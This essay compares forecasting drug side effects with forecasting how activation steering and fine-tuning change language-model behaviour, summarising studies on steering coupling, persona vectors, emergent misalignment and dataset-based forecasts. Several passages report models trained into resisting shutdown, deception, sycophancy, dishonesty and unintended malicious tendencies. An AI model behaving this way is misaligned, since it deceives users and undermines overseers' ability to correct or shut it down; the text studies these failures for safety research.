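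When researchers do forecast moral effects, the results are mixed. The 2008 experiment on lowering serotonin suggested that citalopram would make people reject fewer unfair offers, and in 2010 it did. The forecast about propranolol and racial bias also came true, though the evidence is weak. The forecast about moral dilemmas got the direction wrong. Levy's team still counts that result as confirming its hypothesis. It can do so only because the loosest version of the hypothesis is that propranolol will alter moral judgement in some way, which is too vague to help a doctor much.

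Forecasts become less reliable when they depend on several steps. If three independent steps each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 34 per cent. In 2014 Levy's team listed greater trust as a possible effect of the combined contraceptive pill, because studies had linked the pill to higher levels of oxytocin and a nasal spray of oxytocin had seemed to make people more trusting. Larger studies have since found that the spray does not increase trust on average, so the forecast has lost much of its support.

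A forecast of the average effect would still not be enough. Levy's team argues that researchers also need to know how a drug interacts with a person's existing dispositions and with the illness it treats. They would have to learn this for a very large number of drugs, including many that doctors prescribe for physical illnesses.

### Activation steering as a kind of drug

Of the ways to change a language model, activation steering is the most like a drug. It has a dose, it acts on everything the model reads and writes, and its effect stops when the developer switches it off. The developer adds a fixed list of numbers to the activity of one layer at every token:

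h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the layer's original activity, v is the steering direction, n adjusts for the usual size of the activity in that layer, and α is the dose. To find the direction for a behaviour such as conciseness, researchers take the model's average activity on prompts that encourage it and subtract the average on prompts that discourage it.

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues reported the side effects of steering in two Gemma models and a Qwen model, each with 4 to 12 billion weights. They tested 67 behaviours, ranging from help with coding to the handling of risky requests, and could reliably steer 52 of them in each Gemma model and 47 in the Qwen model. For each steerable behaviour, they found the widest range of doses at which the model still wrote sensible text, much as early drug trials look for the highest dose that people can tolerate. They then tried five doses on 96 prompts,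 which produced about 128,000 answers per model, and a grading model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Depending on the model, 33 to 50 per cent of behaviour pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. Steering a single behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few exceeded a full point in the smallest model. Steering the smallest model towards taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent affected only nine.

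As a control, the team steered in random directions, which changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects depend on the direction of steering. No placebo-controlled drug trial has measured nearly as many dispositions in the same people. But the main results combine the answers to all six types of prompt, so they could hide a large change in only one type of situation.

One pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variance in these effects. Steering that made a model take more initiative also tended to make it explain more and give more guidance, and it made the model less concise. Steering in the opposite direction had the opposite effects. In answers without steering, the leading pattern explained no more than 10 per cent of the variance, so steering seems to make behaviours change together that otherwise vary more independently. Longer answers accounted for at most 19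 per cent of the measured effects.

This regularity should make side effects easier to forecast, but it mostly concerns the style of answers. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the team removed the main pattern. Safety-related behaviours also fitted into the patterns differently in Gemma and Qwen models, so a developer could not assume that results from one family would apply to the other.

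### Forecasting the effects of steering

Developers have tried to predict the side effects of steering by comparing directions. If the direction for conciseness is similar to the direction for refusing requests, they might expect steering one to change the other. Ong's team found that similarity predicts side effects poorly. It explained at most 19 per cent of the variation, and the best of several refined versions explained 23 per cent. Similarity to the refusal direction did not help predict changes in refusal at all.

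Comparing steering directions cannot fully predict side effects, because the effect of A on B often differs from the effect of B on A. In the smallest Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. For these pairs, any forecast based only on similarity must get one effect wrong, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A.

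The team therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently:

forecast = (W v) · r

The direction v represents the behaviour the developer plans to steer. W estimates how a change at one layer will affect a layer four or five steps later. The list r is a probe that detects the other behaviour from the activity at that later layer. The team learned both W and r from fewer than 2,100 ordinary answers per model, without steering anything.

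For the tenth of side effects that it flagged as largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. The method was less good at ranking all the side effects of a behaviour. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, whereas two measurements of the same effects on different prompts correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9. The method therefore left most of the predictable variation unexplained.

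The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour it affected, since some behaviours changed easily whatever the team steered. A list of these sensitive behaviours identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but making the list required measuring many side effects first. The team could also forecast the effects of steering a new behaviour by assuming they would match those of the most similar behaviour it had already measured, which gave correlations of about 0.5. A pharmacologist who expects a new SSRI to act like the older ones makes the same kind of forecast.

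The descriptions of the behaviours were almost useless for forecasting, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on individual values. A developer therefore can't rely on common sense about which virtues go together and needs to examine the model itself. Even then, these forecasts predict a grading model's ratings, and blind human ratings put the answers in the same order as the grading model's for only four of the 15 behaviours the team checked.

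### Forecasting from a model's internal activity

Training changes the weights, so its effects are harder to simulate, but researchers have used similar directions to forecast them. Persona vectors are persona directions for single traits, such as evil or sycophancy. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Runjin Chen's team showed that these vectors predict how narrow fine-tuning will change a model's personality. If a developer knows that a dataset moves the model's activity towards the evil direction, they have a reason to inspect the data before training.

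*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in a model's first stage of training and that vectors from this stage can still steer the finished assistant. A developer could therefore identify them long before choosing any fine-tuning data. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method could not find usable vectors for every trait, and that steering two traits at once sometimes made them interfere with each other, as two drugs can. It remains unclear whether a set of vectors stays accurate after fine-tuning.

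Other evidence suggests that no single direction will be enough. Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that neither a general misalignment direction nor distance from the training data could predict how rewording a question would change a model's answer. A direction fitted to each dataset did better, but the researchers needed answers from models they had already trained to fit it. Their earlier correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness seems to come from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so forecasts for a single question would be less accurate.

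Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate training by steering. They ran the training examples through the original model, averaged its activity, and added this average to its activity while it answered test questions. On one Qwen model this took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for the training it replaced. The table gives results for four datasets that changed the model's preferences, although neither a keyword search nor a language model reading the data could detect that they would.

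| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York had the wrong direction. The researchers also reported the best result from a range of steering strengths, so the method would probably do worse if they had to choose the strength in advance. Steering with a dataset's average can thus reveal a risk that nobody would notice by reading the examples, but not yet its size.

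### Reading the training data

The simplest way to forecast side effects is to read the training examples and think about what they might teach. This failed for the insecure-code experiment. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the experiment's researchers, describes a small survey in which his team asked people to predict the result before learning it, and the respondents did not expect what happened.

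Ye and colleagues tested such forecasts more systematically, using 64 datasets that resembled ordinary training material to varying degrees but changed a model's behaviour. Machine-learning researchers read examples from each dataset and chose which of eight behaviours it would cause, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. The final analysis included 168 forecasts by 21 researchers and excluded four people who failed an attention check.

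Sixty-three per cent of the researchers' choices were behaviours that the dataset caused. Most of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, so random guesses would have been right 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, was right 86 per cent of the time. If only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent, the model 57 per cent and random guessing 12.5 per cent.

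The 86 per cent figure overstates the model's skill at this. When it did not pick the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than the human experts were. The 57 per cent figure is better evidence that the model can learn something from the data that people miss. The researchers had some sense of when they were guessing, since they were right more often when they felt confident.

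### Forecasting known failures

Forecasters in Ye's study chose from a list, but a developer more often needs to know whether a particular dataset will cause a particular problem in a particular model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions of this kind, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. The correct answer was yes if fine-tuning increased the failure by more than harmless training normally would.

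Many forecasters gave probabilities, which the team scored using AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. Models forecasting the results of their own training scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance, so they seem to have no useful inside information about how training will change them.

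GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done very well in Ye's study, answered only 48.8 per cent of questions correctly on a set where half the correct answers were yes. In Ye's study, the model could succeed by naming one likely behaviour for each dataset, but here it had to judge each failure separately, and many of its guesses would have been false alarms.

Chen's team then built a forecaster. A language model rates how consistently the dataset encourages the failure in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure usually increases and how often the original model already shows it. The team tested the forecaster on new datasets and on stronger models than any in its training data. It scored 0.801 and was right 69.7 per cent of the time on the balanced set.

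The team also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure increased, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The failure increased in about 22 per cent of the cases in the full test, so always forecasting 22 per cent would score about 0.17. The new forecaster scored 0.134, a moderate improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206 even with the same four pieces of information, because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

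The forecaster relies almost entirely on its rating of how broadly a dataset encourages misbehaviour, so it is better at predicting that a dataset will cause trouble than at predicting which kind. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from an ordinary dataset, the trained models often chose fewer bad answers, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in conversations.

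### How far a lesson carries

In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reported a regular relationship between how well a model learns a bad habit and how far the habit spreads. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then tested them on others. They varied the amount of data, the step size and other settings. The results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

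Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the rate of bad answers on the trained subject and q is the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. The slope b shows how readily the habit spreads. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, a model that gives bad answers 50 per cent of the time on the trained subject would give them about 31 per cent of the time on the other. If the rate on the trained subject were 90 per cent, the rate on the other would be about 61 per cent.

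Models from different families often fell on roughly the same line. To test whether these lines could forecast results, the team fitted each line without one of the models and then predicted that model's results. The predictions explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy and 67 per cent in unsafe answers. One exception was an Olmo model trained on advice about extreme sports, whose slope for unsafe medical answers was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

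This forecast comes later than the others because it needs the rate of bad answers on the trained subject, which developers can measure only after training. They also need a line relating that subject to the second one, fitted to results from models already trained and tested. With that line, they can estimate how a new model will behave on the second subject without testing it there.

Training settings mostly moved models along the line, so a setting that reduced spread also weakened the intended lesson. Restricting training to the last three layers changed the line itself. In a Qwen model, it lowered the slope for unsafe answers by a median of 0.28, whereas changing the adapter's size or penalising large weights changed it by no more than 0.13. Which layers are trained can therefore matter more than how many parameters are. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely to new subjects whichever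 layers the team trained.

### Trial runs on copies

Developers can copy a model, train the copy, measure its behaviour and delete it, then repeat the process with different data. Doctors can't test a drug on a copy of a patient, and the closest alternative is a crossover trial, where people change between sessions and remember the earlier tests. This design is also hard to use for effects that take months to appear.

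One trial run may not reveal every side effect. Evans says that models trained separately on the same data vary in how misaligned they become, and Ye's team found that some side effects disappeared when it repeated a training run with the same data. If a side effect appears in 30 per cent of training runs, a single run will miss it 70 per cent of the time, while ten runs have a 97 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

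Repeating the full training of a large model would be very expensive, so developers might use a smaller model for the trial. Ye's team identified its datasets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and 82 per cent of them had the same effect on a model about eight times as large. But a trial on a small model can miss a side effect, as one on GPT-4o-mini would have done for insecure code. Ye's results suggest that this is most likely when the effect is hard to predict, which is also when a trial would be most useful. When language models could predict a dataset's effect, it appeared in all five of the other models 84 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when none could predict it.

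Drugs have a different advantage in that knowledge about them accumulates. Citalopram is the same molecule in every packet, so doctors can build on each study and use the results for decades. Developers keep changing their datasets and models, so a thorough study of one combination may be less useful for predicting the effects of the next.

### Behaviours nobody has listed

Nearly all of these forecasts start from a list of behaviours. Ong's team listed 67, Chen's 16 and Ye's eight. Ong's method can forecast changes in behaviours that developers cannot steer, but someone must still name each behaviour and build a probe for it. A trial run has the same limitation, because the copy may change in ways that no test measures. Developers also have to choose which situations to test, and Dubiński's models looked safe unless a prompt resembled their training data.

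Ye's team did try forecasting without a list. It showed Claude Opus 4.8 examples from each dataset and asked for four possible side effects. In 19 per cent of cases, none of the four matched the behaviour that the dataset was meant to cause. This is encouraging, but a guess could count as a partial match, the score ignored false alarms, and researchers had already thought of the behaviours. Chen's team suggests a stricter test that hides some failure modes from a forecaster while it learns, then checks whether it can still predict that a dataset will cause some kind of misalignment.

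Forecasters can look for a kind of side effect only after someone has discovered it, so their lists grow as people find new ones. One of the eight behaviours in Ye's study was acting as if it were the 19th century, which few people would have thought to test for before GPT-4.1 did it. Similarly, doctors now ask patients on dopamine agonists about gambling because earlier patients gambled away their savings. Anthropic found the dishonesty in Opus 4.7 only after releasing the model.

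Earlier results can also lead to a wrong forecast. When Betley and colleagues tested models trained to comply with harmful requests, they did not find the same broad misalignment, so a developer might have concluded that such training would not cause it. Anthropic trains some models to answer every request so that its staff can measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, these models had some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended, and its staff had been using the models without knowing this.
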